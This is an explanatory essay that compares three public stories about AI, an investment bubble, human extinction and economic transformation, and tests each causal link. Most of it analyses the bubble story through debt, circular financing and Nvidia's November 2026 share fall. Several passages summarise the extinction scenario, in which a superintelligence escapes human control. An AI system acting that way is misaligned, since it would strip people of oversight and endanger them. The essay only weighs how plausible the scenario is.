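# How the bubble, extinction and transformation stories about AI explain the steps between today and their end states

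## Three stories about AI and the question of how we get there

Much of the public argument about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading centers on three stories. In one, an investment bubble bursts. In another, humanity goes extinct. In the third, machines largely run the economy. Each story connects the present to an end state, the outcome it predicts, through a causal chain, a series of links that each lead from one condition to the next. Debate tends to focus on the end states, but the links deserve at least as much attention because people can check them before the end state arrives.

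### What each narrative predicts

According to the bubble story, investors have put far more money into AI than AI companies will earn back, and the end state is a market crash once enough investors realise this. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron bases his case on company finances, and in *Why Are We Still Doing This?* he refers readers to his long analyses of the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, focuses on the technology. Morris (2026), in *VET*, a framework for analysing talk about AI, describes him as believing that the current technical approach will never succeed, and cites Marcus's 2024 post "Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent".

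In the extinction narrative, companies build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People then lose control of it and die. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present the strongest version of this story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, considers it a serious possibility, and Morris records him giving odds of 10%, 20% and even 50%. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) broadens the end state by grouping the collapse of civilisation and the permanent subjugation of humanity with extinction, on the grounds that these outcomes are about as large and as irrevocable.

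In the transformation story, AI takes over most work, speeds up science and raises output far beyond what human labour could produce. Its end state is an economy run largely by machines. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, have both written essays telling this story, and the investor Marc Andreessen wrote a more combative version in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives write, takes as its example of utopian thinking Altman's 2024 essay on "the intelligence age", in which he promises "shared prosperity to an unimaginable degree". But the transformation story doesn't require prosperity to be shared. Amadori and colleagues report that Altman and Amodei both expect demand for human labour to disappear. They also describe the "intelligence curse" of Luke Drago and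 Rudolf Laine, who fear that states that can get their wealth from machines will have little reason to educate their citizens or leave them free.

More than one of these stories can come true, since a crash can come before a transformation, and some people who expect both are relaxed about it. In late October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion of its market value in a few hours, its worst day ever. The newsletter AI For Humans, in *Is This The "AI Bubble" Finally Popping?* (2026), conceded that investors had put too much money into AI and called that a good thing. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has described how the technology could succeed while its backers lose money. Companies that sell an end product usually have the best margins in their industry, but Slok found that the companies making AI models and applications have the worst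 margins in theirs (Fortune, 2026).

The extinction story requires very capable AI, so it shares its early steps with the transformation story, and one person can hold both. Amodei, who wrote one of the best-known accounts of a transformed world, also gives a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, a figure that includes deliberate misuse. Both stories conflict with Marcus's version of the bubble story. If the current approach to AI stalls for good, their first steps won't happen, or will at least be delayed until a different technology makes them possible.

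### How scholars sort the narratives

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, built VET to help the public judge what they read about AI. The name stands for valence, how good or bad a speaker thinks AI is; effectiveness, how well they think it works; and trajectory, how fast they expect it to improve, spread and change things. Morris finds four common positions in American media. The last column of the table below compares them with the three narratives.

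| Morris's label | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Nearest narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | positive | strong | fast | transformation |
| Doom | negative | strong | fast | extinction |
| Denial | negative | weak | slow | bubble, in Marcus's version |
| Normalcy | neutral to positive | moderate | slow | transformation over decades |

Morris argues that all four positions exaggerate something, so the labels are deliberately unflattering. They fit the bubble narrative poorly. Marcus falls under Denial because he thinks the technology is weak, but a bubble is a claim about the price investors paid, and Slok's version doesn't require the technology to be weak.

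Other scholars cut the field differently. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, whose scheme Morris sets out to improve on, distinguish existential risk, accelerationism, immediate risk and "balanced" risk. Morris objects that the last of these names sounds like the right answer. It would take in the Normalcy position, which in Morris's view could leave the public unprepared for fast change. Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, find three doctrines among experts:

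- dominance, in which the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming military and economic power over everyone else;
- extinction, in which humanity loses control of superintelligence;
- replacement, in which AI takes over many human tasks but leaves the basic structure of economics and geopolitics standing.

Holders of the dominance and extinction doctrines expect progress at about the same pace. They disagree on one step, whether anyone will learn to control a superintelligence in time. The essays by Altman and Amodei fit such categories only loosely. Amadori and colleagues classify them under replacement, the doctrine that expects the least upheaval, while Morris classifies them under Hype.

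In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one founding text from each of three groups: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for Yudkowsky's side of the argument; Andreessen, for those who want to speed AI up; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, for critics who care most about present harms such as surveillance and bias. They conclude that all three groups present AI's path as already fixed. Three texts are a small sample, and the third fits the conclusion badly, since Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say it treats AI as something communities can reshape or refuse.

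In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) ask whether AI will transform society at all, for good or ill. They divide the field into transformationalists and skeptics, and trace the first camp to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge declared a technological "singularity" inevitable, a point past which machine intelligence would change human life beyond recognition. He said the process leading there could not yet be predicted and was "not important". Ten years later he predicted the same end state but named some of the mechanisms that would lead to it. Technological progress would keep accelerating, intelligent machines would set off an explosion of further intelligence, and competition would drive people to try to build such machines first.

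Most of this scholarship records where people think AI leads, how fast, and whether they welcome it. Less of it examines whether each story's steps from today to its end state are plausible.

### The missing step

In April 2026, Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, wrote about the steps between today's AI and its predicted end states in *The missing step between hype and profit*. He compares a flyer from the campaign group PauseAI, which leaves "Step 2" blank, to a 1998 *South Park* episode in which gnomes steal underpants as part of a business plan. Phase 1 is to collect underpants, Phase 2 is a question mark, and Phase 3 is profit.

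PauseAI objects to the companies racing to build superintelligence. PauseAI (2026) reported that two months before Heaven's article, more than 300 people marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, demanding that chief executives publicly support a pause. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, argued that a pause was the only sensible course if the companies don't know how to make the technology safe. Heaven instead used the same image to question the promise of profit, drawing on studies of AI in the workplace.

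It works just as well against the campaigners' own fears, because "companies build superintelligence, then everyone dies" also leaves out the steps in between. Katja Grace (2022) had already examined the extinction argument this way in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She wrote it out as a series of premises, beginning with the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, listed the reasons for believing them, and then looked for flaws.

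Four questions make the test usable on any link in any of the three narratives.

1. Does the author name a mechanism, something that would actually bring the next condition about?
2. Can outsiders observe progress along the link?
3. Is there a precedent?
4. What would show the link to be false?

A link is specified if it has a mechanism, shows observable progress and could turn out false. If an author asserts the next condition without saying how it comes about, the chain has an unexplained jump. Precedent helps in judging how likely a link is, but a link can be specified without it. Some events happen for the first time, so a missing precedent lowers confidence in a link but doesn't rule it out.

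One link in the transformation narrative is that AI finds promising drugs faster, so cures arrive faster. The mechanism is clear, but Morris challenges it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the other parts allow. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve, it would still take eight years even if AI made discovery instant. Progress is observable, since anyone can count the drugs entering trials and the drugs regulators approve. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 are a precedent, but Morris uses them as a warning. The pandemic went on after scientists invented them, because many people could not get a dose and others refused one. The link would look false if candidate drugs multiplied for a decade while approvals stayed flat. It therefore passes the test, which shows only that it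 is clear enough to argue about, and it may well be weak.

Unexplained jumps often come from treating processes that move at different speeds as one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people confuse the time a technology takes to develop with the time it takes to deploy, and so make badly wrong predictions. He estimates that a new research idea needs ten to twenty years just to reach a solid demonstration in the laboratory. Morris similarly separates technical progress, adoption and impact within the trajectory dimension, and gives the example of self-driving cars, which spread slowly even after they had better safety records than human drivers. Adoption can also be very quick, as it was for ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in its first two months. Neither case shows how fast the next technology will spread, which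 is a reason to ask the second question about adoption separately.

### The arithmetic of a chain

A chain holds only if every link does. For a chain of three links, A, B and C, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The probability keeps falling as a chain gets longer. Five links at 80% each give 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the whole chain is unlikely even though each link is likely. For a five-link chain to have even odds, each link needs a probability of about 87%.

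The chance of both A and B depends on how likely B is given A. Suppose someone looking ahead from today gives A and B a 50% chance each, but B is nearly certain to follow once A has happened. The chance of both is then close to 50%, not the 25% that comes from multiplying the two figures. People who multiply today's probabilities for each link, as though the links were independent, can make a sound forecast look absurd.

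The reverse mistake is to take a figure for the later links as a figure for the whole chain. In PauseAI's account of the London march, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10% and 50% *if* companies succeed in building superintelligence. Someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of succeeding should multiply, and arrives at 6–30%. (Russell's "most experts" is his own summary. The individual estimates that Amadori and colleagues list run from 0%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, for Yudkowsky.)

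Multiplying the probabilities of a route's links, even correctly, gives the probability of that route alone, and other routes may reach the same end state. If three five-link routes to a crash each have a 33% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 70%. Real routes are seldom independent, because they tend to share links. If all three need the same first link, which has an 80% chance, the combined chance drops to about 64%, and adding more routes that need that link cannot raise it above 80%. Most routes to extinction share such a link, the building of superintelligence.

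A low probability for one detailed scenario is therefore weak evidence against its end state, unless the scenario covers most of the ways of getting there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different routes lead to the same outcome, so nobody needs to know which one events will take. This avoids multiplying the probabilities of a long series of steps, but they still have to show that the routes converge.

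## How an AI investment bubble is supposed to burst

The bubble story has the best paper trail of the three, because companies publish accounts and central banks study them. Its proponents disagree about why AI will disappoint investors, but they describe much the same chain:

1. Companies spend far more on data centres than AI earns.
2. Debt and circular financing fill the gap. (Financing is circular when a supplier funds customers who use the money to buy its products.)
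3. A trigger, such as a default or a bad set of results, makes funders withdraw.
4. Chip orders and share prices fall.
5. Lenders lose money and the wider economy suffers.

*Russell's Teapot*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), makes a technical argument like Marcus's, that language models have hit a dead end, and a financial one like Zitron's, that no AI company has a feasible path to profit. The first looks weaker now because models have kept improving fast, but the second doesn't depend on it. In *Hyperscale Normalization*, Zitron (2026) argues that the boom has lasted so long anyway because people who ran failed or dishonest businesses have seldom faced consequences, so executives and markets have learned to manage appearances instead of fixing problems. This explains why the boom has continued better than it explains how it would end.

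Central banks describe the later links in similar terms, but as risks and not as a forecast.

### Spending and revenue

The rating agency S&P projects that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX may together invest more than $7 trillion in AI and data centres between 2025 and 2030 (EconoTimes, *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure*, 2026). That averages almost $1.2 trillion a year.

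AI developers earn much less. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Adding other developers' revenue to OpenAI's would not give a reliable total, because companies count sales differently. Anthropic, for example, counts sales through partners in full. The big technology companies also use their data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud computing, which already make money. So the gap is large, but outsiders can't measure it exactly.

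INET argues that the way developers charge prevents the gap from closing. Subscribers pay a flat $20 or $200 a month and have every reason to use the models as much as they can, so the fees don't cover even the cost of running them. Chinese rivals offer similar performance for less, which makes it hard to raise prices. Charging by use would cover the running costs, but customers couldn't tell in advance what a request would cost and would have to pay for the model's mistakes. This argument does identify a mechanism, but INET supports it with the structure of the fees, not with accounts that separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of training new models. Those accounts matter because a company can make money on each customer and still lose money overall.

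INET also compares costs and benefits for the whole US economy. Using a productivity estimate by Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, it calculates that AI will add $2.9 trillion to output between 2025 and 2035, while the industry invests $4.5 trillion (both in 2017 dollars). The country would therefore gain about 64 cents of output by 2035 for each dollar invested. This result depends heavily on the productivity estimate, and Arnon's is more than twice that of Daron Acemoglu, another economist INET cites. The calculation also leaves out any benefit after 2035. Extra national output isn't the same as investors' profit, because customers may keep most of the gain, or AI companies may profit by taking revenue from existing businesses even if the economy barely grows.

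### Debt and circular financing

Until 2026 the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, could pay for much of their AI investment from their own cash flow, according to the US Federal Reserve's November 2026 Financial Stability Report, as summarised by Fan Zhijing (2026) in *美联储重磅报告* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. They now borrow heavily. Adrian (2026) says in a paper for the European Central Bank's forum that the largest technology firms finance about half of their AI investment in credit markets.

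Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports the Fed's finding that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023. The Fed also found that such borrowing made up about 31% of the debt issued by financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Bank of England's figure is 8%, but it measures only hyperscalers' bonds, as a share of bonds from all financially strong companies.

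The Fed also found more than $3 trillion of commitments at seven large technology companies that don't appear on their balance sheets as debt. More than $1 trillion of that is rent on leases that haven't started. Most of the rest comes from take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. The total also includes guarantees, including promises to cover the shortfall if a building or a batch of chips is worth less than expected. The rating agency Moody's found that similar obligations at five companies had grown from $350 billion in 2023 to about $2.8 trillion, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026).

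These totals sound more alarming than they are. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Fed's number from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion:

| Type of commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion |
| Leases yet to start | $1.14 trillion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $115 billion |

The total counts decades of future payments at face value, so it would be much smaller in today's money. Guarantees make up only about 4% of it. Most of it is what rich companies have promised to pay for their own buildings and supplies. But developers and suppliers borrow against those promises, so they can be in financial trouble even when the companies that made the promises are sound.

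Circular financing, in which companies invest in their own customers, is harder to measure. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips, while Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Some of what Nvidia and Microsoft invest can therefore return to them as sales. Suppose, in the purest case, that a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and investors see strong demand, although no outside customer has paid for anything. In the foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warns that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

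Suppliers in many industries finance their customers. This does no harm if those customers have paying customers of their own, but it is dangerous if they don't, because the supplier then loses its sales and its investment at the same time. For example, SB Energy is building a campus in Ohio where OpenAI is to pay rent. In August 2026, Nvidia signed a guarantee to pay up to $105 billion if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay. If OpenAI ran out of money, Nvidia could lose a customer and owe that customer's rent. Nvidia signed after the date of the filings that Cape Fear Advisors used, and including this guarantee raises the share of guarantees from 4% to about 7%.

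### What the chips have to earn

Suppose a company borrows $500 billion to buy AI chips that last five years, and repays the loan evenly over that time. The chips lose $100 billion of value a year. The company owes $250 billion on average, so at 8% interest it also pays $20 billion a year, which brings the annual cost to $120 billion. If it keeps half of its revenue after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, it needs $240 billion of revenue a year to break even.

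In general, with C for the cost of the chips, L for their lifetime in years, r for the interest rate and m for the margin before these costs:

Revenue needed per year = (C/L + r × C/2) / m

The lifetime of the chips matters most, and it is also the number people know least about.

| Chip lifetime | Loss of value per year | Interest per year | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $167 billion | $20 billion | $373 billion |
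| 4 years | $125 billion | $20 billion | $290 billion |
| 5 years | $100 billion | $20 billion | $240 billion |
| 6 years | $83 billion | $20 billion | $207 billion |
| 8 years | $63 billion | $20 billion | $165 billion |

Cutting the lifetime from five years to three adds $133 billion to the revenue needed, while raising the interest rate from 8% to 12% adds only $20 billion. The margin also matters a lot. Lowering it from 50% to 40% raises the five-year figure to $300 billion. If INET is right that fees don't cover running costs, the margin is negative and no amount of revenue would be enough.

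Technology companies mostly assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in late 2025 that two or three years is more realistic for AI chips, because better ones keep replacing them. The usual answer is that old chips can still do less demanding work. Both views can be partly right, since a chip may run for eight years but earn most of its money in the first three.

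Adrian also points out that the debt may outlast the chips. If the company in the example had ten years to repay its loan, it would still owe $250 billion after five years, when the chips were worthless.

The standard reply to the bubble story is that revenue is growing fast enough to close the gap. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The same formula gives the growth required. A company with $50 billion of revenue, about OpenAI's current level, and the $500 billion of chips from the example needs the chips to bring in $1.2 trillion over their five-year life. If revenue grows by 37% a year, it reaches $240 billion in the fifth year, but the five-year total is only about $705 billion. That leaves the company about $250 billion short after running costs. To break even over the whole period, it has to grow by about 58% a year.

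That is well below OpenAI's growth over the past year and well above its growth over the past two months. It also assumes that the company can serve the new customers without buying more chips. A company that bought $500 billion of chips every year would need $1.2 trillion in annual revenue by the fifth year, when it would be paying for five years' worth of chips. S&P's projection implies that six companies together will spend more than twice that much on average each year, although part of the money is for buildings, which last far longer than chips. So the reply holds only if revenue grows faster than the spending needed to produce it. Anyone can check this each quarter, which makes it the best test of the bubble story.

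### Why nobody can name the trigger

Proponents name many events that could set off the collapse. INET lists an energy shock from the war with Iran, high interest rates, a squeeze on investment from the Gulf states, and a run on private credit funds, which lend to companies in place of banks. The ECB mentions worries about financing and competition from cheaper AI models, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, adds delayed profits and a loss of public trust, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). The vaguest trigger comes close to saying that prices will fall when investors change their minds. The ECB warns that "a shift in the AI narrative" could bring prices down abruptly, according to Xinhua's *ECB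 warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

There is a respectable theory behind this vagueness. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that long good times make a financial system fragile, because they encourage people to borrow in riskier ways. He distinguished three kinds of borrower:

- hedge borrowers, whose income covers both interest and repayments;
- speculative borrowers, whose income covers the interest but who need new loans to repay old ones;
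- Ponzi borrowers, who can't even pay the interest without borrowing more or selling assets at a higher price. (Minsky didn't mean that they were committing fraud.)

As more borrowers move from the first group towards the third, a smaller shock is enough to bring the system down. Today's hyperscalers still look like hedge borrowers. A developer that loses money each quarter and has promised to pay for years of computing is closer to the third group, even if it raises much of its money by selling shares.

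In *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger used Minsky's ideas to describe how past crises unfolded. Something new, such as an invention, creates opportunities for profit. Credit expands and prices rise, and outsiders buy because they have watched others get rich. Then some insiders sell, prices stop rising, and borrowers who were counting on a further rise get into trouble. Finally everyone tries to sell at once. Kindleberger distinguished the remote cause of a crisis, the growth of credit and speculation, from its immediate cause, which may be almost any incident that destroys confidence. On this view, it is unreasonable to expect anyone to identify the trigger in advance.

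This is a convergence argument, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares make about extinction, and it has the same burden of proof. It is also hard to prove wrong because it gives no date. Marcus wrote in 2024 that a collapse might be imminent, and more than two years later the industry is raising more money than ever.

INET made a checkable claim in an article that draws on data up to March 2026: private credit was drying up, and developers would run short of money. Fan's summary of the Fed's report confirms that private credit funds were still limiting withdrawals in the autumn and that more money was leaving them than coming in. But developers did not run short, because AI companies found other lenders, mainly in the bond market, and borrowed more than before. The bubble chain requires AI funding as a whole to fail, and the trouble in private credit did not cause that.

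### From chip orders to lenders

Once funders withdraw, developers who depend on outside money cancel or delay orders, chipmakers' sales fall short of what their share prices assumed, and investors sell. Take-or-pay contracts would slow this down, because they require the largest companies to keep paying for a while even if they change their minds. The loss would still occur, but the buyer would bear it instead of the supplier.

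Who holds the debt determines whether the damage then reaches the rest of the economy. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of data-centre debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and the utilities that supply them with power. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that nobody knows exactly where the risk lies, which could worsen a sell-off because investors would sell everything that might be affected.

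The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, gives the fullest official account of this link. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, quotes its description of AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank put the hyperscalers' combined debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at just over $4 trillion. This is more than the Fed's $3 trillion partly because it includes ordinary debt and partly because the Bank counts a different set of companies, which includes SpaceX but not Nvidia or Broadcom. Both figures measure what the companies might have to pay, not expected losses.

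Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. Together with chipmakers and data-centre operators, they are borrowing more than some large governments, including Britain's. The Bank expects the industry to need even more in 2027 and to draw on more sources, including private credit and riskier corporate loans. It thinks the commitments could come under strain in a general crisis, or if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue.

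The Bank describes two ways in which this could hurt people who own no AI shares. First, the industry's demand for money may already be pushing up interest rates around the world, for governments and households as well as companies. Second, after a severe crash, large investors who lost money on shares might have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to cut their borrowing. Those sales would raise countries' borrowing costs.

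A milder version of this happened just before the Bank published, during the fall in Nvidia's shares. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, and some hedge funds made the fall steeper by cutting their borrowing. Prices then partly recovered, and the Bank found little effect on other markets. One week isn't conclusive, but it shows that share prices can fall a long way without causing lenders to fail.

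Other official estimates point to limited damage. The ECB simulated a severe shock to global private credit and found "limited" direct losses for euro area financial institutions, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, judged the risks to financial stability moderate, as long as AI companies meet high earnings expectations. But the harm in 2008 came largely from lenders who stopped trusting one another, which is harder to estimate than direct losses and would not show up in a simulation of them. So although the last link has a clear mechanism, its strength is very uncertain.

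### How often booms end in a crash

The closest precedent is the boom in internet and telecoms shares in the late 1990s. The Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. That boom also involved circular financing. Lucent, which made telephone equipment, promised customers about $8 billion in loans and other financing to buy its products. One customer, a young telecoms company called Winstar, went bankrupt within weeks after Lucent refused it more financing in 2001. The episode included every step of the bubble story, including a supplier losing its sales along with its customers.

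The Fed expects spending on data centres to outpace the telecoms boom soon, according to Fan. But the companies doing most of the spending are far more profitable than Winstar was. Investors tend to buy everything in the last stage of a mania, but Adrian notes that they still distinguish between AI-related companies, paying high prices for some chipmakers while selling shares in software companies that AI might replace.

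Famous crashes are a biased sample, because booms that didn't end badly rarely get into books about manias. To avoid this bias, Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You's *Bubbles for Fama* (2019) looked at every case since 1926 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40 cases, prices fell by 40% or more within the next two years. Crashes were more common after steeper rises, following about 80% of rises of 150% relative to the market.

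The title refers to Eugene Fama, an economist who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. The results partly support him. On average, investors who bought after the steep rise did about as well as anyone else, because the industries that kept climbing made up for those that crashed. Even when prices did crash, they first rose around another 30% over about six months, so an investor who had correctly identified the bubble would have seemed wrong during that time.

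A steep boom has roughly even odds of ending in a crash within two years. That risk is much higher than an ordinary industry's, but far from the near-certainty in Zitron's or INET's account. With only 40 cases, several of them from the same years, the true rate could easily be 40% or 65%. The method is also hard to apply to AI, which spans chips, software, cloud computing and power supply, because some of these have risen far more than others. Greenwood, Shleifer and You found signs that help identify the more dangerous booms, such as volatile prices and companies selling a lot of new shares. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 is an example of such a share sale.

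How much a crash hurts the economy depends on debt. In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied 17 countries over about 140 years and found that bubbles fed by borrowing led to deeper and longer recessions than other bubbles did. The American recession after the dot-com crash lasted eight months. The dot-com crash was the natural comparison for AI in 2024, when the hyperscalers were still paying for their investment mostly from their own profits, but it fits less well with each year of heavy borrowing.

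### What happens to the technology

A crash in AI shares wouldn't prove that the technology had failed. Internet use kept growing after the dot-com crash of 2000, and Amazon, whose shares lost more than 90% of their value, became one of the largest companies in the world. Investors had correctly expected the internet to become important but misjudged which companies would profit from it, how much and how soon. AI shares could likewise fall because competition had lowered the price of AI services, which would benefit users while hurting investors.

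A crash could still slow the technology. Developers who can't raise money can't buy as many chips, and they train and run fewer models, so the events in both the transformation and extinction stories would take longer to happen. The telecoms companies of the 1990s left behind fibre-optic cable that others bought cheaply and used for decades. An AI crash would leave buildings and power connections of lasting value, but most of the chips in those buildings would be out of date within a few years.

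## The fall in Nvidia's shares in November 2026

Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value between its record high on 6 October 2026 and 20 November. Gary Marcus and the economist Dean Baker, who had both long called AI a bubble, wrote that it was now bursting. Critics had described the chain of events they expected before the fall began, so we can compare it with what happened.

In June, *Marcus warns OpenAI IPO could sink AI supply chain* (Stan, 2026) reported that Marcus expected OpenAI's stock-market listing to run into trouble as businesses cut their AI spending, and that he expected the trouble to spread to Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips. In October, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* described Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for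 these customers and noted that they were already under pressure.

### What happened in November

The leadership crisis became public on 8 November, when Nvidia's board said it had opened an independent investigation. The shares then fell by as much as 10% on reports that the board was preparing to remove the chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to The Irish Times' *Nvidia board weighs Huang's future as shares tumble* (2026). On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned and that Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, would stand in for him. Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the board's chair said Huang left after disclosures about personal conduct that broke company rules.

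The shares opened 14% down that morning but closed only 4.3% lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Shares in two rival chipmakers, AMD and Broadcom, each rose by more than 5%. The S&P 500 and Nasdaq indexes rose over the five trading days to 13 November while Nvidia's shares fell, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). So investors at first mostly treated the crisis as one company's problem.

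The following week, investors sold almost everything connected with AI. *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) reports that Meta lost 12.6%, Alphabet 10.3%, and Microsoft and Amazon more than 7% each. On 17 November, Nvidia reported revenue and a forecast that were both higher than analysts expected, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). Its shares still dropped another 3.7% three days later, according to *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing Bloomberg figures.

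The size of the fall depends on the dates one compares:

| Company | Fall | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 12.75% | five trading days to 13 November | EconoTimes |
| Nvidia | over 36% | month to 17 November | Oreskovic |
| Nvidia | over 29% | end of October to 20 November | EconoTimes |
| Nvidia | 32.7% | start of 2026 to 20 November | Baker |
| Oracle | 48.1% | start of 2026 to 20 November | Baker |
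| CoreWeave | 18% | end of October to 20 November | EconoTimes |
| CoreWeave | 44.8% | start of 2026 to 20 November | Baker |
| Nebius and Iren (neoclouds) | over 35% each | end of October to 20 November | EconoTimes |

Much of the fall came before the crisis. Bloomberg put Nvidia's loss since the end of October at about $1.4 trillion, and Baker put it at more than $2.5 trillion since the peak. The two counts may not match exactly, but the difference between them suggests that Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion before anyone outside the company knew of the investigation. CoreWeave's shares rose slightly in the week Huang resigned, though they were more than 30% lower than a month earlier.

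### How far the chain had got

The first two links, heavy spending and the borrowing that pays for it, were in place long before November. It is still unclear whether AI will eventually earn enough to justify the spending. In September, Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, said that the return on the hyperscalers' new investment had been falling since 2024, according to *“AI空头”思考*, an article by Long Yue for the Chinese business outlet Wallstreetcn. If the trend continues, he expects that by mid-2027 even the best-placed of them will earn less on that investment than the money costs them.

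In the third link, a trigger makes funders withdraw. There was a trigger, but by early December it wasn't clear that funders were withdrawing. Many people expected Nvidia to withdraw first. CNA's *Who is Colette Kress, the interim CEO replacing Jensen Huang at Nvidia* (2026) reported that Kress had often resisted Huang's riskier bets, and The Wall Street Journal reported that she would probably rein in Nvidia's deals with customers. But when she presented the results, she said only that the company would remain selective. Nvidia's guarantees for its partners had grown by $9.5 billion over the previous quarter, to a maximum of $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

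Other funders had been moving in different directions since the spring, before the leadership crisis began. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) puts global AI funding at $239 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153 billion in the second and $103 billion in the third. But it also cites a Morgan Stanley projection that companies will issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than double the 2025 total.

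Share prices had fallen, but there was no sign of a fall in chip orders, so only half of the fourth link had happened. In the chain, cancelled orders cause the fall in share prices, whereas in November investors sold because they feared what would happen to orders. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, twice as much as a year earlier, and forecast $130 billion for the next. It also raised its growth forecast for the following financial year from about 70% to 75%.

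As Kerravala points out, the quarter ended before Huang left, so only the forecasts can show whether his departure hurt demand. Nvidia made those forecasts itself and had a strong interest in reassuring investors. It also put off the detailed filing it normally publishes on the same day as its results. Take-or-pay contracts would delay any fall in sales.

A few data-centre projects had run into trouble before the shares fell. In October, Baker (2026) wrote in *High-Priced Chips in Warehouses* that Oracle was trying to delay payments on a site in New Mexico by claiming that events outside its control had disrupted the work. Microsoft had pulled out of a large British project, citing problems with power and environmental approvals.

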